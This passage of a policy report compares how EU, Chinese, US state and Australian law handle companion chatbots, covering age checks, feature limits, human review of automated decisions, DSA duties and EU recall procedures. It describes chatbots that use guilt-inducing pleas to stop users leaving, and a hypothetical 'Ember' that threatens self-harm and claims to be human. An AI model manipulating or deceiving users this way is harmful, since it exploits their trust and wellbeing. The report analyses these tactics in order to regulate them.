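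The bans may still have some effect, since a company that fears a fine can drop a feature without telling anyone. But the first authority to bring a case will have no precedent on what "purposefully" or "significant" means, and it should expect the company to contest both.

### China's rules for companion services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued them with four other agencies. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and communication style to provide the public with continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research if these do not involve such interaction. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI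 Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) concludes that the Measures probably do not extend to providers based abroad, because the text does not mention such providers.

Article 8 forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, or damaging users' real relationships. It separately forbids emotional manipulation that leads users into unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Only the ban on manipulation requires a harmful decision, so the authority can enforce the ban on induced dependence without proving any further harm.

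According to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* (2026), Article 10 requires warnings about over-dependence, guidance on emotional boundaries, and protection for privacy and mental health. It also bars providers from designing a service to replace real social contact, control users' psychology or induce addiction.

The student's case would be simple under another provision, which requires the provider to end the session promptly when a user asks to leave and forbids it to obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. The rule protects adults as well as children. A transcript of the plea would supply most of the proof needed to show a breach, and nobody would have to measure the plea's effect on the student.

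The Measures ban providers from offering minors virtual intimate relationships, such as a virtual partner or family member. Providers need a guardian's consent to offer other human-like services to children under 14. These rules depend on age checks, which minors can evade by registering with an adult's details.

The Measures also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins says this applies to users who show signs of excessive dependence or addiction, while Just Security says it applies to every user. A provider that reminds everyone complies under either interpretation.

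Much of the system operates before any complaint. A provider must assess the safety of its service and report to the provincial regulator in any of these situations:

- before it launches the service or adds human-like features to an existing one
- when new technology changes the service significantly
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- when risks arise that may affect national security or the public interest
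- in other circumstances that the regulator specifies.

Even small services must be assessed at launch, and providers must assess them again when their user numbers reach the thresholds. The regulator reviews the reports every year and can order a new assessment if a provider skipped one. Although the law aims to prevent emotional dependence, the assessment has no separate heading for it, as Just Security points out. Dependence appears only indirectly, for example in figures on how long people use the service.

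As a second check, app stores must confirm that a companion app's assessment and filings are complete before listing it. If they find a violation, they must respond, for instance by refusing to list the app, issuing a warning, suspending its service or removing it.

If a service poses a significant risk, officials can summon the provider's legal representative and require corrections. For violations that other laws do not penalise, they can issue a warning or a public reprimand and set a deadline for correction. They may also require the provider to suspend new registrations or the service itself. If the provider refuses or the case is serious, they can order it to stop the service and fine it between RMB 10,000 and 100,000 (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum rises to RMB 200,000 (about $30,000) if the violation endangers life and health and has harmful consequences.

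These fines are trivial for a large company, and the EU's maximum is more than a thousand times higher. The pressure to comply comes from regulators' power to stop a service or keep it out of app stores. China's two largest consumer AI apps, Doubao and Qwen, shut down their user-built characters when the Measures took effect, but general assistants stayed open.

The Chinese text also has weaknesses. It does not define how much catering to users is excessive or when an interaction becomes "ongoing", so providers have to guess. Article 8 also bans political content, including material that undermines national unity or promotes "historical nihilism". A provider therefore answers to the same regulator for both its chatbot's statements about history and its users' attachment. Another country could, with good reason, adopt the rules on dependence and exit without the political ones.

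### Companion-chatbot statutes in US states

Twelve US states have passed statutes on companion chatbots. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have procedures to prevent content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must protect these users from sexually explicit material. New York's S3008C also focuses on detecting suicidal thoughts, referring users to crisis services and reminding them that they are talking to a computer.

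None of these duties would help the student, who knows he is talking to software and is neither suicidal nor a minor. California's statute is much easier to enforce than the EU's ban, because an inspector can check whether a notice appears. But it does little to help an adult who has read the notice and still cannot stop using the chatbot.

Georgia, Connecticut and Washington bar chatbots from discouraging users from taking breaks. Washington's HB 2225 and Oregon's SB 1546, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also cover reward loops and messages in which the chatbot acts as if the user were abandoning it. According to Just Security, these two states' rules on manipulative tactics protect only minors, and no US statute for adults resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence.

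State statutes also differ from the Chinese rules in how they are enforced. Those in California and New York are enforced through lawsuits, attorney general action or penalties after the product is in use. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) finds that state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose but do not give anyone the power to halt a running system. In a wider survey of 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, Perez found that only seven had binding requirements on stopping a system. A state that wants a chatbot off the market will usually have to rely on another law and may face a free-speech challenge.

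| Law | What an authority must show | The student's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| EU, point (a) | A manipulative technique, a distorted decision and likely significant harm | Probably lawful, because the harm is too slight |
| EU, point (b) | Exploitation of age, disability or social or economic situation, with distorted behaviour and likely significant harm | Lawful, because he belongs to no protected group |
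| China's Interim Measures | A companion service that induces dependence or obstructs a user's exit | Unlawful |
| California SB 243 | A missing notice, safety procedure or protection for minors | Lawful, if the notices and procedures are in place |
| Washington HB 2225, from January 2027 | A prohibited tactic used on a minor | Lawful, because he is 22 |

### A ban on a kind of tool

The EU has recently tried another method by banning "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of people into fake nudes. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The new point (ba) of Article 5(1) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is the same as for manipulation.

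An authority does not have to show that the image influenced anyone's decision or caused significant harm. To prove a breach by a provider, it can show either that producing such material is the system's intended purpose, or that the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, obtainable without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A person or organisation that uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes breaches the ban only by using it to make such material.

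This wording works for general-purpose tools. An image generator that can draw anything can stay on the market if it has reasonable and adequate safeguards against requests for fake nudes, but one that readily produces them is unlawful however it is advertised. An inspector can test this in an afternoon with photographs of a few consenting volunteers.

A legislature could use the same form to prohibit chatbots that try to keep users who have said they want to leave, if this behavior is the system's purpose or a reproducible result that the provider has failed to prevent. An audit like that of De Freitas and colleagues would then supply most of the proof, and the student's age and health would no longer matter.

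The comparison with fake nudes is limited because a fake nude wrongs the person in it as soon as someone makes it, while a chatbot's plea does harm through what the user does next. Some harmful influence also can't be recognised from any single output. A chatbot that agrees with a troubled user every night for a year may never produce a sentence that an inspector would mark as unlawful. Bans on outputs are therefore much better suited to pleas, threats and fake countdown clocks than to flattery.

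### Too broad or too narrow

Critics can object that such definitions will cover either every general assistant or almost nothing. Just Security observes that a writing assistant can turn into a confidant and a study bot into a friend. China's Measures reach products that nobody built for companionship if "ongoing emotional interaction" includes these relationships, and miss a great deal if it does not. Goutbeek says that most companion-like use happens on general-purpose systems, and that many people start with practical tasks and come to trust the system with personal ones. In a US survey that Goutbeek cites, up to 42% of high-school students said they or a friend had used AI as a friend.

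The first months under China's rules give the objection some support. The largest companies removed custom characters but did not change their assistants, and smaller companion apps kept running. A user who lost a character could move to one of those apps or keep confiding in an assistant.

The law could define the services it covers by how people use them. Goutbeek proposes duties of care for any system that people use in emotionally sensitive ways, judged by observable patterns of use rather than marketing. This would stop a company from avoiding the law by calling its companion a productivity tool. A provider that does not want these duties would have to actively discourage such use. But every assistant with 100 million users will have some who are lonely, so the rule would need a threshold, and the regulator would need reliable data from the company to apply it.

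The breadth of the definition matters much less when a law bans particular conduct. Forbidding a tax assistant to plead with departing users doesn't make it less useful, so the law can cover all chatbots without deciding which of them are companions. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already applies to general-purpose systems, and the European Commission expects their providers to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against reasonably foreseeable manipulation.

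The complaint that a ban covers almost nothing is strongest against Article 5, because all of its conditions must be met together and no decisions appear to have been made under it. Its defenders can reply that a fine of 7% of turnover needs a demanding test, and that without the harm threshold the ban could reach ordinary advertising. These are fair reasons to keep Article 5 for the worst cases, but weaker reasons to rely on it alone, since in most cases of dependence an authority will never be able to prove that the harm reached the threshold.

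A specific ban on pressuring users to stay when they say goodbye, covering adults as well as children, would fill part of the gap with little harm to useful products. Goutbeek recommends one for the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, with guilt-inducing messages as the main example. It would need careful wording, because a ban on emotional pleas would miss the "one more thing" message, which was the most effective in the trial by De Freitas and colleagues. China's rule against obstructing an exit would probably cover that message. The ban would also need an exception for emergencies, so that a chatbot can still direct a suicidal user to help after the user has said goodbye.

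## Limiting users, features and uses

Banning one kind of plea leaves the rest of a companion chatbot unchanged. To do more without removing the product, a regulator can limit who uses it, what it can do, or which decisions people may hand over to it. Such limits suit products that help many of their users, but they are easy to get wrong. Age checks misjudge some people's ages, and an official meant to make the final decision may approve whatever the software suggests.

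### Age limits

In November 2025 Character.AI, one of the largest companion apps, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. No authority ordered this, but the company faced lawsuits from bereaved families. *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank that opposes such bans, describes the move as a response to California's new statute. Character.AI phased the limit in over about a month, starting with a two-hour daily cap. Teenagers kept their accounts and could still make stories and videos with the characters.

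Australia ties age checks to what a system can produce. Fraser and colleagues describe an online safety code that industry drafted and the eSafety Commissioner enforces, with penalties of up to AUD 49.9 million. Providers must assess the risk that a system will generate sexual material, self-harm material or instructions for violence. If the risk is high, they must check users' ages and control access. If it is medium, they can choose between age checks and safeguards against the harmful output. The code also covers platforms that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and GitHub, which must hold their customers to it. Because the test concerns content, a chatbot that produces nothing sexual or violent may need no age check, even if a 14-year-old becomes very attached to it.

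In the United States, the GUARD Act would ban AI companions for under-18s and make providers verify ages. Senator Josh Hawley introduced it in October 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if the current Congress ends in January 2027 without passing it. A milder Senate bill, the CHAT Act 2.0, would rely on users' stated ages and require parents' contact details and protective settings on minors' accounts.

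### How often age checks go wrong

Suppose a service has 100 million users, 10% of them minors, and its age test is right 95% of the time for both groups:

10,000,000 × 0.05 = 500,000 minors let through

90,000,000 × 0.05 = 4,500,000 adults wrongly blocked

The test keeps out 9.5 million minors, but nearly a third of the 14 million people it blocks are adults. It does much worse on a service that few minors use, such as an assistant for office work:

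| 100 million users, test right 95% of the time | 10% are minors | 2% are minors |
|---|---|---|
| Minors let through | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Minors kept out | 9.5 million | 1.9 million |
| Adults wrongly blocked | 4.5 million | 4.9 million |
| Adults blocked for each minor kept out | 0.5 | 2.6 |

An authority therefore needs the error rate for minors, the error rate for adults and the share of users who are minors, because vendors' figures can mislead without all three. For example, ITIF cites a rate of 99.3% for 13- to 17-year-olds from Yoti, a company that estimates age from facial photographs. That is the share whom the software judges to be under 25, not under 18. A service that uses 25 as its cut-off would let through only 70,000 of the 10 million minors in the example, but it would also stop most adults between 18 and 24. If that age group makes up 15% of the adults, about 13.5 million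 people would have to prove their age some other way.

Mistakes in an age check matter less if the people it flags get a different version of the product instead of losing access. OpenAI estimates the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long an account has existed and when its owner is active. People it takes for minors get a version with more filters, which adults can leave by taking a selfie. If four in five of the 4.5 million misjudged adults did so, 900,000 would be left with a filtered chatbot, which is inconvenient but much better than having none. The other 3.6 million would have had their faces scanned because the software misjudged their age.

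None of these figures measures evasion. ITIF argues that children often get round bans, for example by using a parent's account, but it doesn't say how often. When the UK began to require age checks on pornography sites in July 2025, Proton, which sells software that can hide a user's location, reported that its hourly sign-ups in the UK had risen by more than 1,400%. This suggests that people evade such rules, but many of the new customers were probably adults who disliked the check, so the number of children among them is unknown.

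There is even less evidence on whether users move to other apps. There appears to be no public count of how many of Character.AI's teenage users gave up companions and how many moved to an app with weaker safeguards. An authority that imposes an age limit should ask for this information in advance, for instance by having the same teenagers surveyed before the limit and three months after it.

### The case against age bans

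ITIF objects mainly that bans take away something useful. In a survey ITIF cites, 72% of young people had tried an AI companion, most of them regarded it as a tool rather than a friend, and many used it to practise social skills or get support. Companions are also available at night, when no adult may be. ITIF adds that banning minors from using companions forces adults to prove their age too, and not every adult has an identity document. It also says US courts may find that a ban violates the constitutional right to free speech.

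The objection about lost support is strong against the GUARD Act, which would exclude minors from AI companions altogether. It is weaker against Character.AI's limit, or against China's rule, which keeps minors from virtual partners and relatives but not from every chatbot. Fraser and colleagues similarly argue that teenagers are not wholly excluded if they can still use systems with adequate safeguards. They accept that some will lose a chatbot they rely on, and want limits introduced gradually and with notice.

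As an alternative, ITIF proposes a "child flag" that parents set once on a device and that apps must check before they show age-restricted material. This would spare adults the face scan. But it protects only children whose parents set the flag, and lonely children with inattentive parents may need protection most. The flag seems best as a first layer, with age estimation for unflagged accounts that show strong signs of belonging to a child.

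### Limits on features

An age limit doesn't help a 22-year-old student whose companion chatbot pleads with him not to delete his account, but limits on features can, because they change the product for everyone. Fraser and colleagues list features that make a chatbot feel like a companion, including expressions of affection, memory of personal details, a consistent personality and unprompted messages. A regulator can limit each of these separately.

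Unprompted messages are probably the easiest feature to give up, since a user who wants to talk can open the app. Memory is harder to give up. A companion whose memory is erased every night should create less attachment, but it will also lose any record that the user described a suicide plan the day before. The CHATBOT Act, a US Senate bill of April 2026, would limit both memory and time for children under 13. For adults, a narrower rule would make more sense, allowing the company to store personal details but not to use them to persuade someone to stay.

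Simulated affection is the hardest to define. ITIF observes that one user may find "please" and "thank you" polite while another finds them sycophantic. This is a fair criticism of a New York bill, S9051, that would ban outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy". It applies much less to a rule on particular statements, such as a chatbot's claim to be lonely when the user leaves, because an inspector can find those in a transcript. ITIF also argues that users prefer flattering models, but the experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest that users don't necessarily benefit from the flattery they prefer.

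Rewards are easier to regulate because an inspector can check the reward schedule in the software. Colorado's HB 1263 prohibits giving users points or rewards at unpredictable intervals to encourage engagement. ITIF would rather let parents switch such rewards off, which would leave adults unprotected.

Time limits can be hard caps or reminders. Users can evade a cap by opening a second account, and many will ignore a reminder. The three-hour reminders in New York and California can also miss heavy users. Someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every evening spends almost 20 hours a week with the chatbot and never reaches the three-hour mark.

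No published trial appears to have tested whether reminders or enforced breaks reduce dependence on companion chatbots. Fraser and colleagues doubt that repeatedly telling users a chatbot is artificial can do much, and ITIF expects users to click through warnings as they do through cookie banners. Both predictions are plausible, and a company could test them cheaply. For eight weeks, it could show a random half of its users a reminder after one hour, and compare how long the two groups chat, how often people try to leave and fail, and how dependent they report feeling.

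### Relational duties and a duty of care

Locks and blocks do little about dependence that builds up over a long relationship, so Fraser and colleagues also want relational measures, which move a user out of a harmful pattern and towards something safer. Their best example is OpenAI's policy. When ChatGPT's systems detect severe distress, they switch the user to a less emotive model. Parents can receive an alert about a child, and OpenAI has proposed contacting the emergency services if the parents cannot step in. Fraser and colleagues criticise the policy because nobody outside the company can check or enforce it.

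Detecting distress reliably is also difficult, as OpenAI admits. Fraser and colleagues use the company's figures, a rate of 0.15% and about 800 million users, to estimate more than a million conversations about suicide each week. Suppose these conversations involve 1.2 million people, and a detector is right 99% of the time both for them and for everyone else. It would find about 1.19 million of them, but it would also flag almost 8 million other people, so 87% of its alerts would be false. Switching those 8 million people to a calmer model would do them little harm, but sending police to their homes might do a great deal, so the more drastic responses need human review first.

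In addition to specific measures, Fraser and colleagues want providers to owe users a general duty of care, which would require them to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm and act in users' best interests. Unlike a list of banned features, this duty would cover features that nobody has invented yet. It would also address the imbalance of power between a company and the people who confide in its product.

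ITIF replies that such duties are so vague that companies could not tell what compliance requires, and might protect themselves by blocking useful conversations about suicide, eating disorders or sexuality. Fraser and colleagues expect this resistance, and note that the UK began with a broad duty for online platforms and ended up with fairly specific rules. They suggest that courts could limit the duty with familiar ideas such as reasonableness, while regulators and industry develop guidance together.

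ITIF's worry is justified if the duty is the only rule. An order to "act in users' best interests" does not tell a company's engineers what to change, and the authority would struggle to prove a breach later. The duty is more useful as a backstop. An authority could use it to demand a company's evidence about a new feature, then order a specific change once it has that evidence.

### Decisions that must stay with a human

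Limits on use bar an AI system from making particular decisions. Illinois bars AI from providing mental-health treatment on its own or making therapeutic decisions, but allows some administrative and supplementary uses (Scribner, 2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*). Nevada prohibits AI systems from posing as mental-health providers and bars systems designed to provide professional mental-health care.

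These laws are better at controlling who offers treatment than where people seek advice. Someone in Illinois can still describe their depression to a general-purpose AI assistant, and ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents had used chatbots for mental-health advice. ITIF prefers Utah's approach, in which licensed therapists help develop a mental-health chatbot and tests must show that it poses no greater risk than a human therapist. This would keep help available where therapists are scarce, but comparing the risks is difficult if the tests have to cover rare, severe harms.

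Texas applied a similar idea to health insurance in a 2025 law, SB 815. The law bars firms that judge whether treatment is medically necessary from using an automated system to make an adverse decision "wholly or partly". They may still use software for administration and fraud detection. Because of the word "partly", an insurer cannot escape the rule just by having a person sign a refusal that the software produced.

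Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is broader in subject but easier to avoid. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person normally keeps some safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the result. Article 22 does little against manipulation, since a manipulated user still makes the final choice.

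In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her score, and SCHUFA maintained that the lender had made the decision. Without the ruling, agencies could avoid Article 22 by leaving the final decision to lenders. Applicants would then have no effective protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency would not have to.

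The ruling could matter for the benefits office whose software freezes payments above a certain fraud score. If officers follow the score nearly every time, the scoring may already count as the decision, even if an officer signs it afterwards. The Court did not set a percentage for how often a score must be followed. In SCHUFA's case, the German court had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal, so an office that departs from its scores in a fifth of cases would have a much better defence.

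A human sign-off is only nominal if the reviewer could not realistically have reached a different result. Guidelines that Europe's data-protection authorities adopted in 2018 require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, who considers all the relevant data. An inspector can test this in practice:

- **Time.** An officer who must clear 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they rejected through one automated process. Cigna disputed this account of its reviews.
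- **Effort.** If officers must write a justification when they reject the software's advice but not when they accept it, agreement becomes the easy choice.
- **Detection.** The inspector can slip in files with known errors and count how many the officers catch.
- **Appeals.** A low rate of disagreement proves little on its own, because the software may usually be right. But if officers overturn 1% of refusals and an appeal body overturns 40% of those it hears, the first review is probably missing a great deal, even allowing for the fact that people with strong cases are likelier to appeal.

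If a review fails these tests, the authority should require fewer files per officer or better information, and not just another signature.

### Design duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to look for risks in their own design and reduce them. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, lists negative effects on minors and serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being among the risks they must assess. The European Commission supervises these services and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. This approach suits slow harms such as dependence, because the Commission can act on a poor assessment without proving that the service injured a particular user.

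On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in this tier. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the service's risks, undergo independent audits, publish a repository of its advertisements and give approved researchers access to data. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI must also assess any new function likely to have a critical impact on those risks before releasing it. Of these duties, giving researchers access to data could be the most useful to other regulators, because companies hold most of the evidence on how people use chatbots.

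Reports give different dates for the deadline. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a summary from the day of the announcement, gives the end of November, while PPC Land gives the end of December. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". The later dates are more credible because four months from 31 August cannot end in November. OpenAI's exact deadline depends on when it was notified.

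The bigger uncertainty is whether the new duties cover ordinary conversation. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and designated it because it can search the web. According to *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026), a request for the names of local election candidates should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. The DSA also might not cover the conversations of someone who confides in ChatGPT every night without searching for anything.

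Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, offer a way to close the gap. Providers must also assess risks from "related systems", and the chat function is arguably one. This seems the better reading, since the same model produces both kinds of answer in the same window, but neither the Commission nor a court has settled the point. Smaller companion apps would still fall outside this tier, so an app with five million users in the EU does not have these extra duties, even if its users become dependent on it.

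An investigation can take years. The Commission fined the shopping platform Temu in May 2026, two years after designating it. Interim measures can protect users in the meantime. Under Article 70, which Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* reproduces, the Commission may order them during proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to users and the evidence so far points to an infringement. The order lasts for a set period, and the Commission can renew it. It could, for example, tell a provider to switch off one feature in the EU for three months.

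The threat of suspension can be enough to make a company withdraw a feature. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded users for tasks such as watching videos, in France and Spain without first submitting a risk assessment. According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, the Commission opened proceedings on 22 April and warned that it intended to suspend the rewards, and TikTok suspended them itself within two days. TikTok also promised to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU, and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August, 105 days after it opened proceedings.

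TikTok's missing report made the infringement easy to show. Once the new duties apply to OpenAI, the Commission could use the same approach if the company released a function likely to make users dependent without first assessing it. If OpenAI submitted a thorough assessment but reached a conclusion the Commission disliked, the case would be much harder, because the Commission would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate. To do that, it would need the kind of trials and audits that an assessment is supposed to contain.

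## Withdrawal and recall under product-safety law

Some products are too harmful to stay on the market, even with limits on their users, features and uses. In the EU, the main power to remove an AI system comes from Articles 79 to 83 of the AI Act, which follow the pattern of the rules on unsafe goods and have applied since 2 August 2026. A national authority first gives the company a chance to fix the problem. If that fails, the authority can order the system off its national market, and the order can then extend to the whole EU.

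### From suspicion to an EU-wide order

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a national market surveillance authority must evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason" to think the system presents a risk to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The evaluation covers whether the system complies with the Act, with particular attention to vulnerable groups. The Act sets no deadline for this evaluation, so it could easily take longer than all the later steps together.

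If the authority finds a breach, it must order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within a period it sets, up to 15 working days. The EU's general market surveillance rules normally give the operator at least 10 working days to comment before the authority issues the order. The operator must then correct the system throughout the EU, not only in the authority's own country.

If the company does too little, the authority must take provisional measures to prohibit or restrict the system's supply in its own country, or to withdraw or recall it there. It then notifies the European Commission and the other member states, setting out the risk, the company's arguments and the kind of breach. The other authorities and the Commission have three months to object, or 30 days if the breach is a prohibited practice such as manipulation. If nobody objects, the measure counts as justified,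 and the other countries must ensure that appropriate restrictions apply in their own markets.

An objection sends the case to the Commission under Article 81. The Commission consults the authority and the company, and decides within six months, or 60 days for a prohibited practice. Both periods run from the original notification, so an objection on the last permitted day leaves the Commission about half that time. If it finds the measure justified, every member state must restrict the system. If not, the country that imposed the measure must lift it.

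An authority can start this procedure on the basis of a risk alone, but it needs a breach of the Act to issue an order. Springlex's *Article 81 Union safeguard procedure* reproduces the recital that lists the systems the procedure covers: high-risk systems that present a risk, systems that breach a ban, and systems that breach the Act's transparency rules and present a risk. Most text-based companion chatbots are not high-risk, so the authority has to prove either a prohibited practice or a missing disclosure. Neither case would likely succeed against the chatbot that pleads with the 22-year-old student.

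The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which the AI Act leaves in place, may also let regulators act against a talking toy or other physical product. It is much less certain that the regulation covers a standalone app.

### One chatbot under both sets of deadlines

Suppose a company offers Ember, a companion chatbot that runs on a model licensed from another company. When users try to leave, Ember threatens to harm itself, and some users have stopped sleeping or eating to stay with it. Ember also tells users it is human. The threats probably breach the ban on manipulation, and the false claim breaches the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. The table shows how long the case would take if the authority relied on only one of these breaches and the company refused to comply.

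| Step | Manipulation | Missing disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Authority begins its evaluation | 11 January 2027 | 11 January 2027 |
| Authority finds a breach and orders correction | 26 February | 26 February |
| Latest deadline for the company | 19 March | 19 March |
| Authority takes Ember off the national market and notifies the others | 22 March | 22 March |
| Last day for objections | 21 April | 22 June |
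| Last day for the Commission's decision, if someone objects | 21 May | 22 September |

The dates assume that there are no public holidays and that the notification arrives the same day. The Commission's decision comes at most 84 days after the first order in the manipulation case and at most 208 days after it in the disclosure case. Users in the first country are protected from 22 March in both cases, but users elsewhere could keep using Ember for another six months in the disclosure case unless their own authorities act.

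The faster deadlines come with a much heavier burden of proof. An authority could show that Ember claims to be human with a few transcripts, but to prove manipulation it would need evidence of distorted decisions and likely significant harm. However, the company could comply with a disclosure order by adding a notice, and the threats would continue. To stop the threats, the authority would have to prove manipulation, and the evaluation would probably take longer than the seven weeks given in the table.

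### Compliant, mislabelled and undocumented systems

Article 82 covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. It could help with displaced decisions, though not with most companion chatbots. The Act's high-risk list includes software that decides whether to grant or revoke public benefits, which would probably cover the fraud-scoring software in the benefits office. Even if that software's documentation were complete and officers could override it, they might follow almost every score because they have no time to do anything else. The authority could then require the operator to remove the risk, for instance by ending automatic freezes on payments.

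The Commission also reviews measures under Article 82, but its approval has less effect. Perez points out that under Article 82 the Commission can find a measure justified and propose others, while a favourable decision under Article 81 obliges every member state to act.

Article 82 also has little to apply to yet. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the requirements for this kind of high-risk system begin on 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A benefits office could therefore use its current software for more than three years before Article 82 clearly covers it. Until then, data-protection law's limits on automated decisions are a better basis for action.

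Under Article 80, an authority can challenge a company that has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. This could apply to some companion chatbots, because the high-risk list includes systems intended to recognise emotions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. A companion that infers sadness from a user's tone of voice could therefore be high-risk, while one that infers it from typed messages is not. The authority can also fine a company that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

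Article 83 covers missing paperwork, such as technical documentation, registration or the CE mark, a company's declaration that its product meets EU requirements. If the company does not fix the problem, the authority must restrict the high-risk system or take it off the market. Missing paperwork is far easier to prove than manipulation, but the company can end the case by supplying it.

### The AI Office's new role

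The Digital Omnibus, the amendment of July 2026, changed who enforces these rules. The European Commission's AI Office could already supervise a system if the same company had developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. It now has exclusive competence over the providers of such systems, except in areas including critical infrastructure, policing and some financial services. It is also exclusively responsible for AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine.

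The amendment was partly a response to slow preparation by member states. According to its preamble (*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*), delays in setting up national governance and late technical standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The AI Office appears to be responsible for ChatGPT on both grounds, because OpenAI developed the model and the Commission has designated the service a very large search engine. National authorities remain responsible for Ember because its maker licenses the model. If the company trained its own model, responsibility would move to the AI Office, even if users noticed no difference. National authorities also remain responsible for most deployers, such as a clinic that uses ChatGPT with its patients.

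The AI Office has the powers of a national authority and some of its own. It can inspect premises, demand access to a system and order a company to keep its data. Before it decides that a company is in breach, it must send the company its preliminary findings and the measures it is considering. It can then order changes within a "reasonable period", or accept the company's commitments and make them binding. If the company ignores an order, the AI Office can impose a penalty for every day of delay, up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of EUR 3.65 billion a year, or EUR 10 million a day, that is up to EUR 500,000 a day.

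This arrangement should make decisions more consistent, since one body can act on several national markets without waiting for other countries' objections, but it may not be quicker. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the Office then has up to four months to say whether it will. In Ember's manipulation case, the national procedure would take less than three months from the first order to the Commission's decision. The new rules also set no overall deadline for the AI Office's own investigations.

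### Recalling a general-purpose model

Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission act against the model underneath an app by requesting that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Perez argues that the request is binding once made, even though the word "request" suggests that the provider may refuse, because Article 101 allows a fine for non-compliance. This is the better reading, since the Commission's choice is whether to make the request.

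The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. A provider with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million for intentionally or negligently ignoring a recall. The 3% maximum is less than half the 7% maximum for a prohibited practice, although recalling a model could affect thousands of products. If a provider's whole business depends on one model, complying with the recall could cost it more than the fine.

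The Commission has milder options. It can first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, or it can request changes that reduce the risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. The Act does not set this condition for a withdrawal or recall, which need only be "necessary and appropriate". A provider would reasonably object that the harshest measure should not require less evidence than a milder one. A careful Commission would therefore evaluate the model first and explain why changes to the model or to individual products would not be enough.

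The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Its signatories commit to holding back, restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model whose risks are unacceptable. Perez objects that each company decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable.

No authority appears to have used Article 79 or Article 93 to remove an AI system or model by early December 2026. Both powers were only four months old by then. A national order against a small company could have gone unnoticed, because Article 79 requires the authority to notify the Commission and other member states but not the public.

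### Stopping powers in other countries

Few laws let anyone stop an AI system. Among 40 instruments, Perez found seven with binding provisions for stopping an AI system: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, two Chinese measures and two Korean framework acts. Some of these provisions are very narrow. California's requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of discovering that the customer has altered the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated.

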